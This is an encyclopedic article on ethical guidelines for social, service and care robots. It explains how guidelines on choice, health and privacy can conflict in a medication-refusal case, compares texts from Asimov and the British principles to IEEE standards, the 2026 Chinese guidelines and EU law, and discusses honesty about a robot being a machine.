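# Ethical guidelines for social and service robots, and why they conflict

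## Social and service robots, and what it means for their guidelines to conflict

Ethical guidelines for social and service robots are published statements of how people should design and use robots that work among them in homes, hospitals, care homes, shops and schools. Researchers, professional bodies, standards organisations and governments have issued them since the 2000s. The guidelines share most values: a robot should be safe, respect the wishes and privacy of the person it serves, and not mislead anyone. But they can conflict when a designer tries to follow several at once, because a robot that satisfies one guideline in a particular situation may be unable to satisfy another.

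A robot's guidelines can conflict even in a small case. A care robot reminds an 82-year-old woman to take a tablet. She understands what the tablet is for and what may happen without it, but she refuses and asks the robot to tell nobody. Concern for her health is a reason to inform her nurse, but her privacy is a reason not to. A designer who has never met her made much of this decision months or years earlier, when settling how the robot would behave.

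### The robots

ISO (2021), the international standards organisation, defines a service robot as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", in personal or professional use. Its 2012 definition also excluded industrial automation. ISO has since dropped that clause, but the International Federation of Robotics' yearly market survey, *World Robotics*, still sorts robots by application, as does everyday usage. A robot arm that welds car bodies is therefore an industrial robot, while a machine that fetches, cleans, guides or lifts for people is a service robot. Hospitals, for example, now use delivery robots for errands such as carrying specimens, which a medical assistant at a cancer centre in Indiana used to do 10 to 15 times a day, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026).

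A social robot has a body and interacts with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, cite Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal whose responses some people find soothing. Such designs draw on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things. Writers differ on whether the body is essential. Nyholm and colleagues discuss chatbots alongside robots, while Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, excludes on-screen avatars and reserves the term for embodied machines that communicate with people to provide a service. Torras's narrower definition makes sense because a machine that moves can follow and watch its user. Torras adds that its physical presence makes it more persuasive than a phone or a watch.

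The Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a social robot now on sale. In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares it to a small lamp with a swivelling head, standing beside a touch screen. It starts conversations unprompted, suggests stretching exercises and reminds its user to take medicine. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks, and says older adults already use it in thousands of American homes.

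A care robot is any social or service robot that people use to care for someone older, ill or disabled. In Durham, New Hampshire, a university laboratory is trying out Hello Robot's Stretch 4, a wheeled machine, in the flat of a couple who could not find enough home care staff. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that several times a day the robot leads the husband, who has dementia, through his exercises or prompts him to eat lunch or drink water.

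The categories overlap. Stretch 4 talks and shows a googly-eyed face on its screen, so it is also a social robot. ElliQ is a care robot when someone uses it for care, and Medicaid, a public insurance scheme, will pay for it as part of home care in Washington State, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) call machines that help people through social contact "socially assistive robots". *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI* (Wullenkord and Eyssel, 2020) places them between robots that assist and robots that communicate.

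Service robots are common, but most are of kinds that raise few of these questions. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports figures from the International Federation of Robotics for a sample of 238 suppliers. In 2025, they sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, which need a trained operator, and almost 34.2 million consumer ones, which anyone can run. The federation does not scale these figures up to the whole industry. Nearly half of the professional robots moved goods. Robots for household chores such as cleaning floors were by far the largest consumer group a year earlier, according to the federation's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. By comparison, ElliQ is in only thousands of homes, and Stretch 4 is still being piloted in New Hampshire.

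### Principles, codes, standards and laws

The word "guideline" covers texts that vary widely in how binding they are. Laws differ from all of them because a court or regulator can enforce a law directly.

| Kind | Who issues it | Whom it addresses | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Groups of researchers, research funders, governments, international bodies | Anyone concerned with robots, often designers and policymakers together | Criticism, perhaps a lost grant |
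| Professional code | A professional society | Its own members, as individuals | Censure or expulsion |
| Technical standard | A national or international standards organisation | Manufacturers, integrators, safety engineers | No penalty as such, but perhaps a lost certificate or contract |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with delegated powers | Whomever the text names, such as the maker, the seller or the operator | Fines, damages, withdrawal of the product from the market |

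The first kind includes the principles of robotics that a British research council workshop drew up in 2010. The second kind includes the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals that can expel members who break it.

Standards are harder to classify because they are formally voluntary but often less so in practice. ISO's Technical Committee 299 prepares those on robotics, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and its standard for service robots is ISO 13482. The revision that went to a vote in August 2024, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers batteries and collisions as well as mental stress, autonomous decisions and data privacy. Two annexes match its clauses to the requirements of European Union machinery law. Once the EU has formally listed such a standard, authorities presume that a product that conforms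 to it meets the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may still choose not to follow the standard, but they must then prove without that presumption that their products meet the requirements.

It is often unclear which of these texts applies. Wullenkord and Eyssel summarise an analysis by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, which concludes that uncertainty about laws and regulations, and about who is responsible when people and robots interact, affects every other ethical issue in the field. A care robot's category may depend on its instructions for use. The ISO draft excludes medical applications, and the federation's survey classifies a care robot as medical if using it requires professional training.

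If a law forbids what a principle recommends, the designer knows to follow the law. But legal force can't settle a conflict between two texts of equal standing, or between two principles on the same list. Even a single set of principles can easily produce a conflict if it names safety, autonomy and privacy.

### The tablet, option by option

Torras describes a general problem much like the tablet case. A robot's useful ability to monitor someone's health has to be balanced against that person's control over her own life, including her choice to refuse treatment. How much her wishes should count depends partly on her state of mind, which is hard to assess and changes over time. This difficulty does not arise for the woman in the example, who is competent, but it would arise immediately for the man in New Hampshire.

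Suppose that the tablet is an anticoagulant, which keeps her blood from clotting and protects her against a stroke. Suppose too that the robot's designer has three short guidelines to follow:

- Choice: do not override or wear down a competent adult's decision about her own treatment.
- Health: if she refuses a medicine whose omission could harm her, make sure that someone able to judge the danger knows.
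- Privacy: disclose nothing about her health without her consent.

The robot can do four things.

| Option | Choice | Health | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the matter and tell nobody | permits | forbids | permits |
| Ask for her reason, explain the risk, offer the tablet once more later, and tell nobody | permits | forbids | permits |
| Repeat the reminder every few minutes until she gives in, and tell nobody | forbids | forbids | permits |
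| Inform the nurse, and let the woman know | permits | permits | forbids |

The table lists a call to the nurse as permitted under the choice guideline, because the woman still decides whether to swallow the tablet. A reader could object that she also decided who should hear about that choice, and that the call overrides this second decision. If the guideline covers both decisions, it forbids the call too.

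One existing product, ElliQ, already has the features that this case involves. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report in *Negotiating independence* that ElliQ can alert clinicians and relatives when it detects worrying shifts in sleep, mood or activity, and that a health goal takes effect only once the user has consented to it, even if a doctor or a daughter proposed it. That consent does not settle what the robot should do if the user later changes her mind.

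### An exact definition

Let A be the set of options available in a situation. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of everything that two guidelines would permit there, including options that nobody has made available. The two guidelines are in practical conflict when

P₁ ∩ A ≠ ∅, P₂ ∩ A ≠ ∅, and P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ A = ∅.

Two guidelines conflict when each permits at least one available option but no available option is permitted by both. In the tablet case, the health guideline permits only calling the nurse, which is the one option the privacy guideline forbids. Under the reading in the table, the choice guideline conflicts with neither of them, but under the wider reading it conflicts with the health guideline.

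The definition requires each guideline to permit at least one option, so that a guideline that is impossible to follow even on its own doesn't count as a case of conflict. For example, a guideline requiring the robot to guarantee that she swallows the tablet would permit none of the four options, since none guarantees it.

Whether guidelines conflict in this sense depends on the situation. If the tablet were a vitamin she could skip without harm, the robot could respect her choice and her privacy by dropping the matter, without violating the health guideline.

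Checking guidelines in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose the health guideline were loosened to require only that she takes the tablet or that someone able to judge the danger knows she has not. Pestering her until she gives in would then satisfy health and privacy, calling the nurse would satisfy health and choice, and dropping the matter would satisfy choice and privacy. Any two of the guidelines can be satisfied together, but no option satisfies all three. With little change, the definition covers such cases too. Guidelines conflict when each permits some available option but no available option is permitted by all of them.

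Using sets also assumes that a guideline sorts options into permitted and forbidden, but a robot can follow many guidelines, such as "Support the user's health", to different degrees. Asking again does more for her health than dropping the matter, and telling the nurse probably does more still. To apply the definition, someone has to decide how much is enough, and a lower threshold may remove the conflict. Designers sometimes disagree about whether two guidelines conflict because they disagree about the threshold.

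### Disagreements of other kinds

Two texts contradict each other when it is impossible to follow both in any situation that they both govern. "Report every refused dose to the clinic" and "never report a refused dose" contradict each other, and somebody has to amend one of them because no improvement to the robot will help. The health and privacy guidelines in the tablet case do not contradict each other, because the robot can comply with both on any day that the woman takes her tablet or is content for the nurse to know that she has not. This is why a designer can read the two guidelines side by side and see nothing wrong.

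Some guidelines only appear to conflict, because they differ in scope or address different people. A nurse's professional code may require her to record every refusal she learns of, while a guideline for manufacturers requires that no health data leave the robot without consent. If the manufacturer builds a robot that doesn't report refusals without consent, the nurse has nothing to record, and both have followed their own guidelines. The conflict becomes real when one organisation is responsible for both sides. A care home that employs the nurse and also sets up the robot has to decide whether refusals reach her.

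A guideline is indeterminate when it is unclear whether a given design or action complies with it. Suppose the robot records the refusal in its own log, which the nurse can open on her monthly visit. The privacy guideline doesn't specify whether this counts as disclosure, so nobody can tell whether it permits the log. In a practical conflict, by contrast, the designer knows what each guideline requires but cannot satisfy both. The two problems often occur together, as they do here, where the log looks like a sensible compromise but may break the privacy guideline.

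### Four kinds of remedy

According to Wullenkord and Eyssel, Wilson and colleagues count a robot's ability to decide between competing obligations among the ethical issues particularly relevant to socially assistive robots. Two guidelines conflict when A, P₁ and P₂ have no member in common. A designer can create a common member by adding an option to A or by narrowing a guideline so that it permits more. Otherwise, one guideline must give way, and either a ranking fixed in advance determines which, or somebody weighs the guidelines against each other in the case at hand.

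Adding an option is the most attractive remedy because it weakens neither guideline. The robot could offer to connect the woman to her pharmacist, so that she discusses the tablet herself and says as much as she likes. Or the people who install the robot could ask her on the first day which refusals she would want her nurse to hear about. Both proposals try to make disclosure with her consent possible, which the two guidelines already permit. If she declines the call and wanted nobody told from the start, the designer has only the original four options.

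Removing some of a robot's options can also eliminate the formal conflict without making the woman any safer. A robot that cannot contact anyone cannot call the nurse, so the health guideline no longer permits anything the robot can do. Leaving the function out may still be right, but the designer should defend it as a decision in favour of privacy.

Narrowing a guideline makes it forbid less, so that at least one action satisfies both guidelines. The privacy rule might gain an exception for serious and immediate danger, or the health rule might cover only medicines that the person's doctor has marked as dangerous to miss. Each exception removes some of the rule's protection, and its wording creates new doubt about what "serious" means and who judges it.

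Ranking two guidelines leaves both intact and determines which one prevails when they conflict. In the most famous example, which is fictional, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being, through action or inaction, and require it to obey orders only when they don't conflict with that rule. Under this ranking, the robot would ignore the woman's request for silence whenever silence might let her come to harm. If the order were reversed, the robot would keep her secret even when a missed dose matters most. A ranking lets her know in advance how the robot will behave, but it treats slight and grave risks to her health alike unless someone adds exceptions, which turn the ranking into narrowing.

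Weighing each case separately takes into account which drug it is, how many doses she has missed, and how much the secrecy matters to her. It also requires a person or program that has this information and can compare these factors. The woman loses the assurance a ranking would give her, because she cannot tell beforehand whether the robot will keep her secret.

The usual philosophical model for weighing duties comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that duties such as keeping promises, avoiding harm and helping others are prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty outweighs them in the circumstances. Ross offered no formula for the comparison and left it to judgement. An outweighed duty still matters. Someone who breaks an appointment with a friend to help accident victims acts rightly but still owes the friend an explanation.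 Similarly, if the risk of a stroke outweighs the woman's privacy, the designer should still respect her privacy by having the robot tell her what it is about to do and pass on only what the nurse needs to know.

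## What the main guidelines ask of designers

The tablet case uses invented guidelines on choice, health and privacy, each one sentence long, to make the conflict between them easy to see. Published guidelines are longer and more loosely worded. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) lists more than twenty sets of principles chronologically. It begins with Asimov's laws because many later authors wrote in direct response to them.

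### From rules for robots to rules for people

Asimov's three laws first appeared in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The third law requires a robot to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two, which cover harm and obedience.

In September 2010 the British research councils for engineering and for the humanities brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to draw up rules for real robots. The group put its principles online in 2011, and a journal published them unchanged as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016).

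The group rejected Asimov's laws mainly because they treat the robot as a person who could keep or break them, when any law should apply to the people who design and use robots. This objection would hold even if engineers could build robots that followed the laws. The group also objected that no robot can foresee every way a person might come to harm, or obey every order when people themselves misunderstand instructions. Asimov, moreover, devised the laws for fiction, and his own plots depend on loopholes in them.

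Suppose the woman in the tablet case has a stroke after the robot keeps her secret. Under Asimov's laws, the robot has failed in its duty. On the British group's view, a robot can't have such a duty, so the group would ask whether the manufacturer, the organisation that set the robot up, or both decided that it would stay silent.

Two American researchers had already rewritten the laws a year before the workshop. Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, published *Beyond Asimov* in 2009. Robohub reprints their three laws of responsible robotics, which come to this:

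- Nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole "human-robot work system" meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles".
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and breaks neither of the other laws.

A work system includes staff and procedures as well as the machine, so putting a sound robot on a badly run ward could still break the law on deployment. The law on roles replaces Asimov's blanket rule of obedience. In a care home, it would let a robot accept a change to a medicine schedule from a nurse but refuse the same change from a visitor. The law on self-protection addresses a familiar failure of automation, in which a machine abruptly hands a problem it cannot handle to a person who is not ready.

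Murphy and Woods's laws are not binding, and they contain nothing specific on privacy, deception or attachment. To meet their demand for the highest standards, a designer has to consult standards written by other bodies, and the laws do not resolve conflicts between those standards.

### The five British principles

Boden and colleagues address people who design, build or use robots. They word each principle twice, once in semi-legal terms and once for the general reader. In substance, the five are:

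1. Robots are "multi-use tools". Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. Designers and operators should make robots comply, as far as is practicable, with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Makers should use design processes that assure their safety and security.
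4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deception, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The authors call this a living document, meant to inform debate, and disclaim any intention of making hard-and-fast laws.

Much of the useful detail is in the commentary. On legal compliance, it calls for the balance Torras describes between useful health monitoring and a person's freedom to refuse treatment, and adds the person's right to privacy. Its example is a care robot that gathers information around the clock and sends it to a hospital. The commentary suggests keeping data only for a limited time and fitting off-switches, but it gives no method for striking the balance.

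On safety, the group removed a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners give a robot a means of defending itself, such as a built-in taser. The group notes that removing it goes further than existing law, under which the only question would be whether the owner had committed an assault without reasonable excuse. Murphy and Woods, by contrast, require robots to have some ability to protect themselves. A designer can satisfy both by building a robot that backs away from a staircase or a vandal and carries no weapon.

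The principle on deception took the group longest to phrase. It allows a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, and the group values robot toys that comfort people who cannot keep a pet. But the group worries that once an owner is attached, a manufacturer could, for example, claim that the robot has needs that cost the family money. Its safeguard is that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. How well that works in practice depends on what people believe about a robot after someone has told them the truth.

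Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but requires none for pets such as dogs. The group thought that robots should be more like cars, so that responsibility for them can be traced. Each robot might come with a searchable online licence naming its maker and the person who acquired it. Designer and user could still share the blame for an accident, but an injured person could use the register to start finding out who was responsible.

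The five principles come with seven messages about how roboticists should conduct themselves in public, such as by working with lawyers and artists and contacting journalists whose reports are wrong. None of the principles mentions fairness or discrimination, though almost every later text does. The user's freedom to refuse appears only in the commentary.

### A code for the profession

*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, a 2014 We Robot conference paper by the computer scientist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard, proposes a code for individual "HRI practitioners". These include researchers, designers, engineers, product managers and marketers, in companies and government as well as universities. University ethics boards review studies with human subjects, but most consumer robots in the United States need little or no ethical review before they go on sale.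 The code is meant to fill that gap. Riek and Howard hoped that professional associations would endorse it, but it remains a proposal that no professional society enforces.

Everything in the code comes under a "prime directive", which requires respect for human persons, including their autonomy, their bodily and mental integrity, and "all rights and protections ordinarily assumed in human-human interactions". The robot, or "robot actor", must also behave, as far as feasible, in a way "at least as respectful of human personhood as human actors". The code gives 15 specific principles under four headings.

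| Heading | Principles |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Respect people's emotional needs. Respect their privacy. Respect human frailty, both physical and psychological. |
| Design | Make the robot's programming as transparent as is reasonable. Aim for predictable behaviour. Apply trustworthy design to hardware, software and data processing. Show the robot's status in real time. Provide an obvious way to opt out, such as a kill switch. |
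| Law | Obey the laws that protect individuals. Make the robot's decision paths reconstructible for lawsuits and disputes. Make informed consent as easy as possible. |
| Social considerations | Use hidden human operators sparingly, and avoid misleading people about whether they face a machine. Take attachment and anthropomorphism into account. Use humanoid form only as far as the design needs it. Avoid racist, sexist and ableist appearance and behaviour. |

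The principle about hidden operators concerns Wizard of Oz, a research technique in which a person secretly controls a robot that seems to act alone. Several other principles, including those on privacy, consent and the kill switch, apply only as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow, a phrase that gives designers considerable discretion.

Riek and Howard explain the principles through cases, which are often more demanding than the principles. Children with autism and older adults can form strong bonds with a therapeutic robot, and removing it at the end of a study may leave them worse off than before. Researchers should plan for this in advance. Where a robot helps someone bathe, designers might have its cameras switch off, and they should give it rules for touch like those that human carers learn in training. In a shop, a robot may be a customer's only way to get service. The customer's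 consent then means little, and the practitioner has to manage the risk.

The authors deliberately leave out how people should treat robots and whether engineers should give robots their own ethical capacity.

### British, European and international texts

The British principles gained some authority when the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design and application of robots, as Boden and colleagues record. The institution revised the guide in 2023. Safety engineers already look for hazards, such as a pinching joint, and estimate the risk from each. BS 8611 adds ethical hazards, which are potential sources of ethical harm, including psychological and social harm. The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical issues, among them deception, loss of trust, robot addiction, loss of privacy, lack of respect for cultural diversity and unequal access.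 The guide is for designers and others who have to carry out a risk assessment. Conflicts between the hazards appear later, when safeguards are chosen. In British practice a guide contains only recommendations, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with BS 8611 as it could with a specification.

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. The resolution does not oblige the Commission to legislate, and it does not bind robot makers. Its annexed charter contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. The designers' licence requires that people be able to identify a robot as a robot when they interact with it. Other lines, including the one on obvious opt-out mechanisms and kill switches, match Riek and Howard's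 code almost word for word. The users' licence forbids users to turn a robot into a weapon or to collect personal information without the explicit consent of the person concerned. The charter also treats the price of care robots as a matter of justice, an issue that the British principles and Riek and Howard's code leave out.

The Parliament's resolution treats Asimov's laws as directed at designers, producers and operators, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code. More controversially, it asks the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then have to compensate for any damage they caused.

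UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, known as COMEST, published its *Report on Robotics Ethics* in September 2017. The commission writes mainly for governments, and its report is only advisory. It names seven values and principles: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, avoiding harm, responsibility, beneficence and justice. The report is distinctive in separating robots that follow fixed instructions from "cognitive" robots that learn and choose among options. COMEST holds the producer mainly responsible for the first kind. For cognitive robots, it says that designers, manufacturers, sellers and users share responsibility, and that codes of practice have to supplement the law. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a broader recommendation on AI, also non-binding, which asks states to make sure that users can easily tell a living being from a system that imitates one.

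IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, has gone furthest in turning principles into standards. It released drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and 2017 and a first full edition in March 2019. According to Robohub, the 2017 draft presented its general principles as questions and concerns, such as how to make autonomous systems transparent. The 2019 edition lists eight principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. These documents are meant for designers and operators of autonomous systems in general, including robots.

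The IEEE 7000 series grew out of that work. IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for handling ethical concerns during design. Other standards in the series cover data privacy (IEEE 7002, 2022), algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003, 2024), fail-safe design (IEEE 7009, 2024) and systems that imitate empathy (IEEE 7014, 2024). IEEE 7001 (2021) replaces the general call for transparency with levels that an assessor can check, set separately for groups such as users and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires an understandable manual, and a higher one requires a way to ask the robot why it has just done something. The manufacturer decides which level a particular robot needs.

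### Two Chinese texts of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots, which perceive their surroundings and make their own decisions. A subcommittee of the national science ethics commission wrote the guidelines. 谷 (2026) reported in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* that research institutions and researchers are to use them as a reference. They are therefore principles rather than laws.

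Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) summarises five basic principles covering human well-being, safety under human oversight, privacy, fairness and inclusion, and accountability. The more specific clauses are stricter than most earlier texts. A robot must carry a prominent marker identifying it as a robot, and it must not imitate a human identity in a way that leads people to mistake it for a person. Developers must also give people a way to suspend, adjust or end its operation. According to 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, if a robot keeps learning and adapting its behaviour, developers must define where its own decisions end and human supervision begins, and set points at which a person must confirm an action.

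The guidelines add duties where the risk is higher. *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) explains that developers must reassess the risks after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting. Developers of robots that interact emotionally must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

Li Tao of Nankai University, whom 刘 interviewed, interprets the principle of putting people first to mean that human safety takes priority over technical efficiency. That ranking is easy to accept, since few designers would want a robot to hurry past a frail person to save time. But it doesn't help when one human interest conflicts with another, as the woman's health does with her privacy.

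The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed on 2 December with a plan for binding rules. Its notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), proposes nine mandatory national standards for approval as projects and invites comments from 3 to 9 December. One of the nine would cover the ethical design of humanoid robots. The consultation concerns only the plan to write this standard, which is not in force and whose content may change during drafting and review. If China adopts it, manufacturers would have to comply, because the Standardisation Law forbids anyone to produce, sell or import goods that fail a mandatory standard.

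周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, describe what the ministry has in mind:

- The robot would keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact, and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. Designs that induce emotional dependence would be illegal.
- Makers and operators would need informed consent for data, automatic protection in private settings, encryption of biometric data, deletion within set times, and permanent erasure when the robot goes for scrap.
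- Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

The duties would apply to developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. But the plan covers only humanoids, so it would exclude ElliQ and Paro, although people turn to both for company. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the other eight standards deal with matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and data recording. Stan also reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. These companies know what is technically feasible, and they have a commercial interest in how narrowly the standard defines "excessive" companionship.

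### Duties under European Union law

Some of these demands are already law in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, the 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. It also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, which matters for a classroom robot that reads pupils' faces. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. As of December 2026, the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, do not yet apply to AI safety components in machinery. They were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. The 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on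 20 January 2027. It keeps the requirement for an emergency stop on most machines and requires autonomous machinery, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions in a way operators understand. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, governs any personal data a robot collects.

### Tool or actor

The deepest disagreement among the texts is over the standard that a designer should use to judge a robot's behaviour. Boden and colleagues call robots "simply tools of various kinds", though very special ones, while Riek and Howard write of a "robot actor" that should treat people at least as respectfully as a human would. Both texts still hold humans responsible for what a robot does, and all of Riek and Howard's principles are guidance for the people who make it.

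A designer who thinks of a robot that bathes people as a tool will compare it with a hoist or a shower chair, and check that it cannot scald or drop anyone and that its camera complies with privacy law. If the designer thinks of it as an actor, the comparison will be with a good carer, who knocks, asks before touching, and looks away when possible. A robot could pass every product safety test and still handle a person in a way that would get a human carer dismissed. The actor standard is better on this point because it covers conduct that those tests were never meant to measure.

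Comparing the robot to a good human actor is less useful when good human actors would disagree. A nurse who learned that the woman had refused her anticoagulant might have to record it, while a friend who had promised silence might keep the promise. The designer has to decide whether the robot is more like the nurse or the friend before using the comparison.

A robot that apologises, averts its eyes and asks permission is also easier to mistake for something with feelings, the illusion that worried the British group. Riek and Howard partly guard against this by limiting humanoid form, but a courteous machine can create the same illusion even if it looks nothing like a person.

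The roboticist and psychologist Tony Prescott criticized the tool view in *Robots are not just tools* (2017). He accepted that most robots of the time were little more than tools, but argued that newer ones would also have psychological capacities once found only in living things, and that people treat robots as more than tools however plainly designers reveal the machinery. Joanna Bryson, who helped write the British principles, had defended the tool view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). Her argument concerns what people ought to build and how they ought to describe it. She argued that people own robots and determine their goals, and that calling a robot a person invites its makers to shift their responsibility onto it. Prescott's evidence about users does not refute this, since attachment to a thing need not create any obligation. It does show that calling a robot a tool will not stop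 users from relating to it as a companion, and designers have to plan for that.

A few texts have gone beyond both views and given the machine duties or a legal status. In its 2017 guidelines, which Robohub reprints, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence requires an AI to follow the same ethical rules as the society's human members to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The European Parliament's electronic persons are another example. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, called in 2017 for a ban on attributing responsibility to robots. COMEST considered it highly counterintuitive to call robots persons while they lack qualities such as free will and self-consciousness. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems need no legal personality. 刘 reports that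 China's new guidelines also make humans ultimately responsible. The tool view has largely prevailed on legal responsibility, but the texts have not agreed on how well a robot should behave.

The guidelines also differ on narrower points. Riek and Howard would allow humanoid form only where the design needs it, while the planned Chinese standard accepts humanoids and regulates how they behave. Even the common requirement for an off-switch can conflict with another rule. If someone hits the switch while a robot is lifting a patient out of bed, cutting the power immediately would obey the instruction to stop, but it would break Murphy and Woods's rule on the smooth transfer of control and might drop the patient. An engineer can satisfy both requirements by making the switch hold the arms still and then lower them slowly.

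### The texts side by side

The table gives each text's most specific provision on seven issues. A dash means the text omits the issue or covers it only in general terms.

| Text | Machine identity | Attachment | User choice | Privacy | Stopping the robot | Fairness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Woods | — | — | Response depends on a person's role | — | Smooth transfer of control | — | People who deploy the robot |
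| Boden and colleagues | Transparent machine nature | No exploiting vulnerable users through illusions | Right to refuse treatment, in the commentary | Comply with law; limit storage time | Off-switch, as an example | — | A traceable person, perhaps through a register |
| Riek and Howard | No misleading people about whether they face a machine | Consider it during design | Autonomy and informed consent | Respect it within design objectives | Obvious kill switch | No racist, sexist or ableist design | Reconstructible decision paths |
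| BS 8611 | Deception is a hazard | Addiction is a hazard | Informed consent | Loss of privacy is a hazard | — | Cultural diversity and equal access | Humans, as in the British principles |
| European Parliament charter | Identifiable as a robot | — | Autonomy and informed consent | Explicit consent | Obvious kill switch | Affordable care robots | Accountable engineers; the resolution also floated electronic persons |
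| COMEST | — | — | Autonomy | Privacy as a value | — | Justice | Shared more widely as the robot decides more |
| IEEE | Levels of transparency | Standard on imitated empathy | — | People control their data | Fail-safe design | Standard on bias | Accountability |
| Chinese research guidelines | Prominent marker; no posing as human | Not a goal to optimise | Informed consent | Collect the minimum | Suspend, adjust or end operation | Inclusion of vulnerable groups | Humans, finally |
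| Planned Chinese standard | Reminder while switched on | No inducing dependence | Confirmation of intimate contact | Encryption and timed deletion | — | Social fairness | Unalterable code on each robot |
| EU law | Disclosure of AI unless obvious | Ban on harmful manipulation | — | Data protection law | Emergency stop on most machines | — | Providers, manufacturers and users with legal duties |

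## Honesty about being a machine, and the illusions that make social robots work

Under most of the main guidelines, designers should be open about a robot being a machine. Yet social robots work partly through illusion. People stroke Paro because it wriggles and squeaks much as a pet would, and it would probably comfort fewer of them if its circuit boards were visible. Designers therefore need to know which illusions the guidelines forbid, which depends on what the user mistakenly believes about the robot.

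### What a robot can mislead people about

A user can be wrong about whether the robot is a machine, whether it has feelings, what it can do, and whether a hidden person is controlling it. The guidelines cover some of these errors better than others.

| False belief | Example | Texts that restrict it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a living creature | A care home resident takes Paro for a seal | British principles, European Parliament charter, Chinese research guidelines, EU AI Act | The Chinese ban on imitation covers human identity, not animals |
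| It has feelings | A robot whimpers when its owner leaves | British principles, if someone exploits a vulnerable user; planned Chinese standard, if the design induces dependence | Feigned feeling that does neither |
| Its abilities are greater or smaller than they are | A robot looks away while a hidden camera records | Riek and Howard's rules on status and predictability; IEEE 7001 | How much detail the maker must give |
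| It acts alone | Someone speaks through it from another room | Riek and Howard's rule on hidden operators | How often "sparingly" is |

BS 8611 lists deception in general as a hazard, so a manufacturer who follows it should assess all four errors, but the standard bans none of them outright. A robot can also be honest in one respect and misleading in another. ElliQ looks like a lamp, so nobody mistakes it for a living creature, but its owner may still believe that it misses her.

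People can credit a robot with abilities it lacks or fail to notice ones it has. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher calls it "superficial state deception" when a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, and "hidden state deception" when it conceals one that it has. The robot with the averted eyes is an example of concealment. Danaher considers concealment much more serious and calls it betrayal, since people take an averted gaze to mean that nobody is watching. He adds "external state deception", in which a robot misleads someone about the world, and would judge it by the same rules as human lying.

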